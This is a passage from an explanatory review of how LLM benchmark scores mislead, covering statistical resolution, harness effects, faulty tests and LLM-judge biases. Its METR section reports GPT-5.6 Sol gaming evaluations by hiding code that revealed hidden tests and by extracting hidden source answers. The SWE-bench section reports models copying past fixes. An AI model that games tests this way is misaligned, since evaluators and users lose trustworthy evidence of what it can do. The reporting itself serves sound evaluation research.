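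Here W is the Wasserstein distance, which is how far questions would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn the benchmark's distribution into the intended one. L is the fastest rate at which the difference between the two models changes with difficulty. If the difference changes by at most 5 points over each tenth of the scale, then L = 0.5. With W = 0.16, the distortion is at most 8 points, so the benchmark cannot reverse any lead greater than 8 points on the intended mix. The top models in a ranking are often much closer than that, so the bound does not rule out a reversal between them.

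The intended mix depends on what the user needs. Someone buying a model for routine bookkeeping has little reason to want many olympiad problems. For users with no particular mix in mind, Sun and colleagues default to an even spread over the scale. They prove that only this spread is guaranteed to preserve the average difference between two models wherever on the scale that difference lies.

### Gaps between questions

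A benchmark can also have gaps in the range of difficulty its questions cover. Suppose training improves a model only on questions of difficulty 0.50 to 0.60, and the benchmark has questions at 0.48 and 0.62 but none in between. The model's chance of success on each benchmark question then doesn't change. A developer who runs the benchmark a thousand times will estimate the score very precisely but still won't detect the improvement.

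Sun and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let G be the widest gap between neighbouring questions, and suppose that a model improves by at least some fixed amount over an interval of width w. If w is no greater than G, the improvement may lie entirely inside the gap. In that worst case, no statistical test can detect the improvement at a rate above its false-alarm rate, however many times the developer repeats the benchmark. If w is greater than G, the interval always contains at least one question, and the chance of detection approaches 1 as the number of repeats grows.

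The theorem allows a model to improve in one narrow range of difficulty and nowhere else. But Sun and colleagues estimate difficulty with a one-parameter item response model, which assumes that greater ability raises the chance of success on every question at least a little. A gap in the questions' difficulty can therefore hide progress only to the extent that real learning departs from this assumption. This may well happen, for example when a model learns a technique that only some questions of middling difficulty require. But then adding questions of the same difficulty on other topics would not reveal the progress either.

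Sun and colleagues analysed 25 benchmarks to see how common these problems are. For most, they tested twelve language models, from 1.7 to 397 billion parameters, with up to 32 attempts at each question. For agent benchmarks, they used published results. Ten of the 25 distributions were at a distance of 0.10 or more from an even spread, and eight had a gap covering at least a tenth of the scale.

Only HumanEval, a set of programming problems, was in both groups. Six of the eight benchmarks with large gaps have 50 questions or fewer, and small benchmarks would have gaps even if their questions fell on the scale at random. The last column of this table shows how wide the widest gap would be, on average, if the same number of questions were placed at random.

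| Benchmark | Questions | Distance from even spread | Widest gap | Widest gap expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.002 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 | 0.014 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.034 |
| AMC23 | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 | 0.105 |
| AIME24 | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.130 |
| AIME26 | 30 | 0.085 | 0.119 | 0.130 |

The gaps in the two AIME competitions are about what 30 questions would produce by chance, so the competitions' main fault is that they are short. HumanEval has a gap almost five times as wide as expected for its number of questions. However, each benchmark has its own scale from 0 to 1, so a gap of 0.1 may represent a larger difference in ability on one than on another.

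### Filling the gaps

Sun and colleagues also propose BenchFill, which adds questions to fill the widest gaps in difficulty. It sets the midpoint of a gap as the target difficulty and gives a language model existing questions of similar difficulty to rewrite. The twelve test models then attempt the rewritten questions, and BenchFill estimates each question's difficulty from their success rates. Later rounds start from the questions that have come closest to the target. After at most eight rounds, BenchFill proposes the valid question closest to the target, and human experts check it before it enters the benchmark.

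Adding three questions to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by between 21% and 39%, with an average of 32.7%. Perfectly placed questions would have reduced it by 35.1%, and a simpler rewriting method with the same budget reduced it by 17.5%. The estimated difficulty of the added questions was on average 0.005 from the target. The true distance is probably larger, because the program chose questions whose estimated difficulty was close to the target.

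Sun and colleagues then used BenchFill to expand the question sets of four mathematics competitions, for example AIME24 from 30 questions to 50 and AMC23 from 40 to 80. A question added in a gap helps only if it separates models of nearby ability. The one-parameter model assumes that all questions do this equally well, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected that assumption for all eight of their safety benchmarks. Rewritten questions may also be so similar to their originals that models pass both or fail both, in which case they add less evidence than the same number of unrelated questions would.

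### The smallest detectable difference

Even a benchmark without gaps may be too short to show which of two similar models is better. Suppose both models answer the same n questions, and each question counts as +1 if only the first model is right, −1 if only the second is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these numbers is the difference between the two scores. If exactly one model is right on a share d of the questions and the difference is small, each number has a variance of about d, so the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n).

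At the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator declares a difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly that size, chance would push the observed gap below the threshold about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gap has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors:

smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √(d/n)

If two models disagree on 10% of 500 questions, the smallest accuracy gap the test can reliably detect is about 4 percentage points. At that gap, the better model is right on about 35 of the 50 questions where they disagree. Detecting a one-point gap at the same rate of disagreement would take about 7,800 questions.

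Adding questions on which two models agree does not make it easier to tell them apart. If the developer adds 500 questions that both models get right, the smallest detectable gap falls from 4 points to 2, but the true gap also halves, because the lead is the same number of questions out of twice as many. On IndiaFinBench, an average pair of models disagrees on 22.9% of the 406 questions, so the smallest detectable gap for such a pair is about 6.6 points. The largest gap between adjacent models in Pall's ranking by strict text matching is 4.2 points.

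The formula assumes that the questions are a random sample from a larger set that the evaluator cares about. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, points out that without this assumption there is nothing to test, because the gap on exactly these questions is a known number. The formula also uses the fact that both models answer the same questions. Treating the two scores as independent samples would require more questions, a median of 2.15 times as many in the comparisons Kotawala studied.

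Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake. Three common sample-size tools give the number of questions for each of two independent groups. If evaluators multiply this number by one minus the correlation between the models' answers to account for the shared questions, they get about half the number they need. In Kotawala's example, with scores of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, they get 515 questions instead of 1,028.

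Some published ratings of benchmarks ignore the number of questions. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives AIME 2024 a discriminability score of 0.74 and MATH-500 only 0.16, based on eleven models, and suggests that MATH-500 may have a ceiling effect. Its measure divides the spread of scores by the average score, which favours hard benchmarks, and counts any two models more than 2 points apart as different. But AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so a single answer is worth 3.3 points, enough to make two models count as different. If two models disagreed on 20% of the questions, the smallest detectable gap would be about 23 points on AIME 2024 and under 6 on MATH-500. MATH-500 is therefore probably better at separating models that score in the middle of its range.

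The threshold Zhu and colleagues use has a similar problem. They count two models as separated if their scores differ by more than 2% of the range of scores on that benchmark. Among the four models with HumanEval scores in their data, this threshold is less than one of the benchmark's 164 questions, and every pair counts as separated.

### Neighbouring ranks on leaderboards

Leaderboards usually give every model its own rank, even when the differences are smaller than the benchmark can detect. Kotawala compared five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in pairs on four tasks from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, for a total of 40 comparisons. In 11 of them, the benchmark was too small to reliably detect a gap of the observed size. These included all seven gaps of 2 points or less, four of the ten between 2 and 5 points, and none above 5.

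If a benchmark has too few questions to reliably detect a gap between two models, failing to find one does not prove that the models are equal. On HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark with 10,042 questions, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B scored 0.46 points apart. One standard statistical test found the difference significant at the 5% level (p = 0.049), and another did not (p = 0.054). HellaSwag has only about half the questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. These models are small and no longer current, but the same arithmetic applies to stronger ones.

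Larger benchmarks do not always separate closely ranked models either. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, but Kotawala found that this was too few to separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs among its top ten models, or six after accounting for the 14 subjects the questions come from. If a model is particularly good at law, its correct answers to law questions are not independent evidence of greater general knowledge. The models ranked fourth and fifth were 6.6 points apart, a difference that 432 independent questions would have been enough to detect. But the difference was concentrated in certain subjects, and accounting for this raised the required number to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

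The lower figure of four unresolved pairs is appropriate if the user is interested only in these 14 subjects and can treat them as fixed. The correction is needed if the subjects are treated as a sample of all those a model might meet, and 14 is a small sample. The count also depends on how the questions are grouped. It stayed at four with random groups but rose to all nine pairs when the questions were grouped by difficulty.

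Independence matters even more on leaderboards for time-series models, which forecast quantities such as electricity demand. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (Sikder and Pillutla, 2026) examines GIFT-Eval, which ranks 128 entries by their average rank on 97 tests drawn from only 28 datasets. The smallest detectable difference in average rank is 6.8 places, but the median gap between neighbours in the top ten is 0.91. The whole top ten spans 11 places, less than twice the smallest detectable difference. The paper estimates that resolving the median gap would take about 48 times as many datasets.

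They found the same problem on four other boards, where the smallest detectable difference was between 3.6 and 19 times the median gap. BOOM was the exception. It uses 2,554 separate series and distinguished all nine neighbouring pairs in its top ten. But series from the same domain may rise and fall together, and when the researchers grouped them into 23 domains, BOOM distinguished only five pairs.

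When differences are this small, irrelevant factors can change the order. If a leaderboard averages ranks, a new entry can change the order of two others by beating one of them on more tests than the other. On four leaderboards whose history was available, Sikder and Pillutla found 43 cases in which two top-ten entries swapped places although nobody had rerun either of them.

Benchmark designers can publish the smallest difference their test can detect along with the scores. Khan and K S (2026) do this in *PolyRoute*, a set of 322 customer messages in twelve languages that systems must send to the right department. They state that it cannot resolve differences below about 4 points among the top systems, and they report four systems as statistically tied with the best. First place therefore means little, but the gap between 61% for the original English model and 97% for the best one is clearly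 real.

### METR's task suite at its upper end

METR, a research group, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. It records or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The length at which that chance is 50% is the model's time horizon. The curve has the same form as in item response theory, with human working time in place of difficulty. To measure a model's horizon well, METR therefore needs tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon.

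In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This briefly narrowed the uncertainty about recent models, but a month later METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger suite as nearly saturated.

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 hours to 66 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model's results on many shorter tasks showed that it could handle at least several hours of work, but it also solved some of the hardest tasks, so there was little evidence of its upper limit. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been real or a statistical artefact.

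With so little evidence at the top, the estimate depends more on how the analyst fits the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes correcting a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values in the fitted curve. Although the models' answers hadn't changed, the correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

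METR has since moved beyond the 228 tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a new round of measurements, published on 20 November. The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Longer tasks should make it easier to find the upper limit of a strong model's ability.

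Some of the new tasks have the opposite problem. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the results useful. If only usefulness is scored, the task has a floor effect and cannot show whether one model came closer to a useful result than another. It will separate models once some of them succeed, or if METR's researchers can reliably grade how close each failed attempt came.

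## How the harness and the scoring rule set the reading

The same model can get very different scores on the same questions, because the score also depends on the harness and on the rule for counting success. The harness is the software around the model during a test. It supplies the prompts and tools, controls the model's memory, and limits how long the model can run.

### Memory between moves on ARC-AGI-3

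ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026 the benchmark's makers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

The harnesses differ in what Astra keeps from one move to the next. The Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, carries forward only the notes Astra writes. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves Astra's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

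The two best scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so the 37 points between them are not a like-for-like effect of the harness. At any one setting the effect is between 36 and 80 points:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
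| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The harness also changes how well the benchmark can distinguish between Astra's reasoning settings. Changing the setting moves Astra's score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness, but by only about 3 points with the Provider Adapter, because every result there is close to the maximum.

OpenAI had already run a similar comparison on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and, once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, also dropped the oldest messages. This left Sol with its recent moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of dropping them,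 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

A low score in the official harness therefore doesn't distinguish a model that never understood a game from one that understood it and then lost its reasoning. ARC Prize chose this deliberately because it wants each model to decide for itself what to write down, and believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. On this view, poor note-taking is a real weakness. But the people who set the human baseline could remember their thoughts between moves, and in that respect the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions they played under.

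Many press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the first figure came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW had printed the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement on Sol's 7.8%.

### When the harness is part of the product

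OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the same settings as customers. ChatGPT and Codex both retain reasoning and condense long conversations, and OpenAI trains its models to work that way. The result with the Provider Adapter is more relevant to someone deciding whether to use such a product or assessing what harm it could do. A test that removes memory the model will have in use can badly underestimate the model's abilities, just as tests with poor scaffolding underestimated GPT-4 Turbo's on CyberSecEval 2.

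This is a good reason to measure the harness and the model together, but not to credit the whole score to the model. If two developers each use their own harness, the gap between their scores reflects differences in both the models and the harnesses, and repeating the tests will not separate the two. ARC Prize now publishes labeled results from both harnesses. It also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. Astra built small programs for particular games, such as a maze solver. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

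A reader therefore needs to know which harness produced a score, what the model could remember, which tools it had, its reasoning setting, and the limits on tokens, time and attempts. Knowing the cost also helps. Astra scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% at high effort, at a cost of about $19,000.

Published results rarely include this much. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results from 30 organisations into one database. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. No record for an agent benchmark included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run. Developers may have published some of these details in places the database does not cover. But where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores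 differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences may be noise, since the 5% threshold does not account for sample size, and readers cannot tell which ones without the settings.

### Three ways to count cheating

METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on the scoring rule alone. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same kind of harness. It then calculated the time horizon from the same runs in three ways:

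| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

In a simplified example, a model attempts ten tasks of the same length. It solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator discards the three cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The tasks are therefore longer than the model's 50% time horizon under the first rule and shorter than it under the other two.

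Counting cheating as failure gives the same score to a model that could not do the task and one that could have done it but took a shortcut. This tends to underestimate ability, although any cheating that METR misses still counts as success. Counting cheating as success gives a stolen answer the same score as a real solution. Discarding the attempts raises the estimate if a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, because it would have failed most of them. In Sol's case, discarding also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval.

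An employer who wants reliable work has good reason to count a stolen answer as a failure, but someone worried about the most a model could do has reason to treat 11.3 hours as a conservative estimate. The Decoder compares Sol with Claude Mythos Preview, which had earlier reached at least 16 hours. Sol falls either below that figure or far above it, depending on the scoring rule.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. It also believes that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a different harness might have produced less cheating.

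### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model receives a problem description and the project's code, then writes a change to it. The change counts as correct only if it passes all the hidden tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, mostly in the tests:

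- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned. A model that fixed the problem with a differently named function failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

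These tests reject correct fixes along with broken ones. The 59.4% amounts to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no fair solution could pass any of them, and every other problem were sound, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, only 2.7 points lower. The true ceiling is uncertain because OpenAI describes the faulty problems as "extremely difficult or impossible" and did not audit the other 362.

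Models can also pass a faulty test by using a memorized version of the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for. In its written reasoning, the model identified roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the description, for at least some problems. The tests therefore reward exposure to the answers as well as programming skill.

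OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing its 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes, the opposite of the fault found in the first audit. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%.

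The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. By the agents' count only 531 tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count it must have passed at least 105. Lenient tests can't explain all of these passes, since they were the main fault in only about 30 tasks by the agents' count and 69 by the engineers'. Some models may have guessed what the hidden tests required, and others cheated. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

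### Wrong answer keys

Wrong answer keys have the same effect on simpler tests. Suppose the key to a 100-question benchmark is wrong for ten questions. A perfect model scores 90, and a model can score higher only by giving a wrong answer that matches the key.

If no model matches the wrong keys, they lower the ceiling and leave the order alone. But a weaker model may make the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, or may have seen the key in training:

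| Model | Questions truly answered correctly | Marks on the 90 sound questions | Marks on the 10 with wrong keys | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 98 | 88 | 0 | 88 |
| Weaker | 92 | 86 | 4 | 90 |

The stronger model answers all ten miskeyed questions correctly and gets no marks for them. The weaker model gets four marks on these questions because its wrong answers match the key. The stronger model leads by only two marks on the sound questions, so the weaker model finishes ahead. As models improve, the leads between them on sound questions shrink, and fewer wrong keys are needed to reverse their order.

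In 2026, the research group Epoch AI made large corrections to FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. It had estimated from a second review of a random sample that about one problem in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the final count of 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

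If every one of those errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored about 58% on the original problems. On the corrected set, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, scored 87% on the main tiers and 88% on the hardest one. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models while the rankings stayed similar, so the errors had mainly lowered the highest score a model could reach. One likely reason the rankings changed little is that most of the problems are private, which gives models little chance to learn the faulty answers.

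Even with a correct answer key, a benchmark score depends on other scoring choices. In Epoch's harness, a model that uses a million tokens without submitting an answer gets zero, the same as for a wrong answer, so the score doesn't show whether the model was lost or nearly finished.

### A score as an inference

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is always an inference, because anyone who treats it as evidence of capability assumes a theory of what capability is. Most evaluators report an average, which corresponds to classical test theory. That theory treats an observed score as a true score plus random error that averages out over many questions.

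Jo and Wilson think this fits people better than language models, whose performance also shifts systematically with the conditions of the test. They write the observed score on question i as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here θᵢ is the model's true score on the question and εᵢ is random error. The other terms are shifts caused by the wording x, by settings h such as how randomly the model chooses its words, and by the context c, including any standing instructions. Averaging repeated runs under the same conditions reduces only the random error. A hundred more runs of Astra in the Standard harness would give a better estimate of its score in that harness, but they would not explain why its score differs in the Provider Adapter.

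To see how much the choice of theory matters, they tested seven small open models on eight tasks, such as spotting sarcasm or choosing a film similar to four others. They asked each question in 20 versions and analysed the answers under four theories, starting with average accuracy and item response theory. These two mostly agreed on the ranking, but item response theory gave one model a lower ability estimate on the easier of two tasks, even though its accuracy was the same on both.

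The other two theories are used to infer separate skills from the answers, and they led to different scores for social reasoning. In the simpler one, poor film recommendations could only mean weak social reasoning. The other added a skill called world knowledge, which could explain the same mistakes, so the models scored markedly higher on social reasoning even though their answers were the same.

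Question wording also affected accuracy. A model's accuracy on a task's original wording differed from its average over the new versions by up to 15 percentage points, with some models doing better on the original and others worse. On a task about causes, two smaller models beat larger ones from the same families with the original wording but lost to them with the new versions. That task has only 146 questions, so the reversals may not hold for other questions about causes. In a brief check on GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, the shifts on the film recommendation task were roughly 0 to 8 points.

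Rewording can also change the question. One of Jo and Wilson's printed examples asks whether "beer" or "wear" rhymes with "declare". The reworded version offers "bear" and "wear", which both rhyme with "declare". This may be only a misprint in the paper, but if the models received this version, some of the measured sensitivity to wording came from a faulty question.

Differing theories of capability explain the disputes over ARC-AGI-3 and METR's figures better than they explain the SWE-bench audits. People can reasonably disagree about whether keeping good notes is part of solving a puzzle, so test designers should state the justification for their choice. But requiring a model to guess the name `get_annotation` is a mistake to fix, because no sensible theory of programming skill includes that ability.

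Jo and Wilson ask evaluators to state what a higher score means, what structure they assume in the tasks, and which conditions they held fixed or averaged over. Evaluators should also check, where possible, whether the conclusion holds under another plausible theory. METR does something similar for the scoring rule with its three readings.

One objection is that benchmarks are engineering tools, and a developer comparing two versions of a model needs a quick score more than a theory. Jo and Wilson accept this use but reply that even a quick score requires an assumption about which variation is noise. The assumption does little harm while the developer keeps the harness fixed and only wants to know which version is better on that test. It matters more when other people reuse the score to compare models from different developers or to decide whether a model is safe to release.

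## What changes when a language model is the judge

An exact-match program can't grade an essay, a proof or a research proposal, so evaluators often use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the answer and gives a verdict. Such a judge can recognise 16848 and 16,848 as the same number, which would have raised Cedar's score by sixteen points. But the evaluator can't inspect the rule the judge follows, and its verdicts may change with the prompt, the order of the answers or the version of the model.

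### Three ways to ask for a verdict

In pointwise grading, the judge scores one answer at a time, for example from 1 to 10. It has to apply the same scale to every answer, and a reader of the results can't tell apart two answers with the same score. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers to the same question. It needs no fixed scale, but it has to detect the difference between the two answers and ignore which one comes first. When grading against a reference, the judge gets the question, a reference answer and the examinee's answer, and should decide only whether the two answers agree, whatever its own opinion about the question.

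Pointwise grading loses information when a judge uses only a small part of the scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four language models grade solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Half of the solutions were wrong. Two GPT-OSS judges used most of the scale, but the scores of two Qwen3 judges clustered near 10. Each Qwen3 judge scored 53% of the wrong solutions above the average for their problem, probably because a few low scores pulled that average down.

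The clustered scores still contained some information. Each judge graded every solution 64 times, and averaging those scores kept small differences visible. Given a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem, the larger Qwen3 judge ranked the correct one higher about 69% of the time (counting a tie as half), compared with 71% for the larger GPT-OSS judge. With only one score per solution, there would probably have been many more ties.

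Grading against a reference can fail when the reference contradicts the judge's own knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen judges on questions paired with either the original reference answer or a false one. The judges graded two candidate answers to each question, one matching the original reference and one matching the false one. With false references, a judge that always followed the reference would score 100%, and one that always followed its own knowledge would score 0%.

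On a set of science questions, replacing the reference answers with random answers of the same type cut Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy as a judge from 96.0% to 36.2% and GPT-4o's from 98.5% to 49.8%. The drop almost disappeared when the new reference was the judge's own answer, so the cause was the conflict between the reference and the judge's answer, not the format of the task. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its drop on these questions from 48.7 points to 66.2. GPT-5, however, lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets.

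Random false references are an extreme test. A more realistic worry is that a fact has changed since the judge was trained, but Lee and colleagues found that judges followed the reference best on facts that change quickly. If the answer key is wrong, as in the original FrontierMath, a judge that overrides it may give a fairer mark, but the score then mixes marks based on the key with marks based on the judge's own answers.

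### Changing only the judge

If the answers stay fixed and only the judge changes, any change in the result comes from the instrument. Yang, Hou and Yang did this in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), using four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model, and two judges from other developers for comparison. Three of their test sets contain pairs of answers, and the fourth contains single answers with three possible grades. The table shows how often the judges matched the human or benchmark label.

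| Test set | Size | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 pairs | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% (GLM-5.1) |
| PandaLM | 894 pairs | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% (MiniMax-M2.7) |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 pairs | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% (mimo-v2-pro) |
| Judge's Verdict | 200 answers | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% (GLM-5.1) |

Using a larger judge improved accuracy on LLMBar, which contains deliberately tricky pairs, and on Chatbot Arena, but not on the other two sets. Most of the gain on LLMBar came from the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, which raised accuracy to 61.7%. Yang and colleagues found that only this step, on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena, was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Neighbouring MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points on the pairwise sets.

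The MiniMax releases may still differ in how well they judge. If exactly one of two judges is right on 10% of LLMBar's 419 pairs, the smallest reliably detectable difference in accuracy is about 4 points. The results do show that a newer or larger judge is not reliably better, and that a judge's accuracy on one kind of answer is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

Better judges were less sensitive to irrelevant features, but all were still affected by them. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 32.0% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts on LLMBar and between 11.7% and 14.7% of the MiniMax judges', with the newest, M2.7, at 14.7%. A measure of bias towards answers with meaningless padding was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. Randomising the order stops position from systematically favouring one examinee, but verdicts that depend on position still add noise to the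 comparison.

### Do judges prefer their own answers?

Several studies have reported that judges also favour answers they wrote themselves. Some of this preference may be deserved, because a good model's answers often are better. Researchers therefore began to count only cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that this still exaggerates the bias. A judge that couldn't answer a question well may also be unsure which of two answers is better, and will then sometimes choose its own by chance.

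One control for self-preference replaces the judge's own bad answer with an equally bad one from another model and leaves the competing answer unchanged. If a judge votes for its own wrong answer 40% of the time and for the replacement 36% of the time, only the 4-point difference is evidence of self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier experimental designs, using 16 models and nine datasets. Uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers. About half of the experiments still had a statistically significant preference. The two findings are compatible because many experiments had over a thousand examples, enough to detect a small effect.

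Some judges still had a considerable preference after the control. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, Gemma-2-9B's was 22.9 points. Among six sizes of Qwen2.5, the three smallest had none, while the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions had preferences of 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points. The Qwen2.5 results cover one model family on one dataset, and most of the judges in the study are now old, but they give no reason to expect stronger judges to be free of the bias.

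The control could also hide some real self-preference. If the replacement answer comes from a closely related model, the judge may favor it for a style that both models share, and the subtraction would remove that part of the preference. The large early estimates have not held up, but a smaller bias remains for at least some judges. An evaluator can avoid the question by not using a model to judge comparisons that include its own answers.

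### Asking the same judge again

Asking a judge the same question several times and taking the majority verdict improved accuracy only slightly when Yang and colleagues tried it. They sampled the verdicts from one judge with more randomness in its output. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on LLMBar was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Voting can't be expected to help a judge that is usually wrong, but the better judges gained little either. By comparison, if a judge is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five votes is right 84% of the time.

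A judge tends to repeat its mistakes when it votes on the same question repeatedly. The error correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if the votes are independent and 1 if the votes on each question are always all right or all wrong. On LLMBar, ρ was between 0.944 and 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and between 0.664 and 0.706 for the MiniMax judges.

To predict a jury's accuracy, Yang and colleagues assume that the chance q of a correct vote varies from question to question according to a beta distribution:

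q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

Here p is the judge's average accuracy. For the judge that is right 70% of the time, the formula predicts an accuracy of 70.6% from five votes if ρ is 0.7, and 70.0% if ρ is 0.95, whereas five independent votes would add 14 points. The formula predicted the accuracy of the real juries to within 2 points, while assuming the votes were independent typically gave an error of 8 or 9 points.

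More votes remove only the random part of the error, as with repeated runs of a benchmark. They can't add a distinction that the judge never makes. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent.

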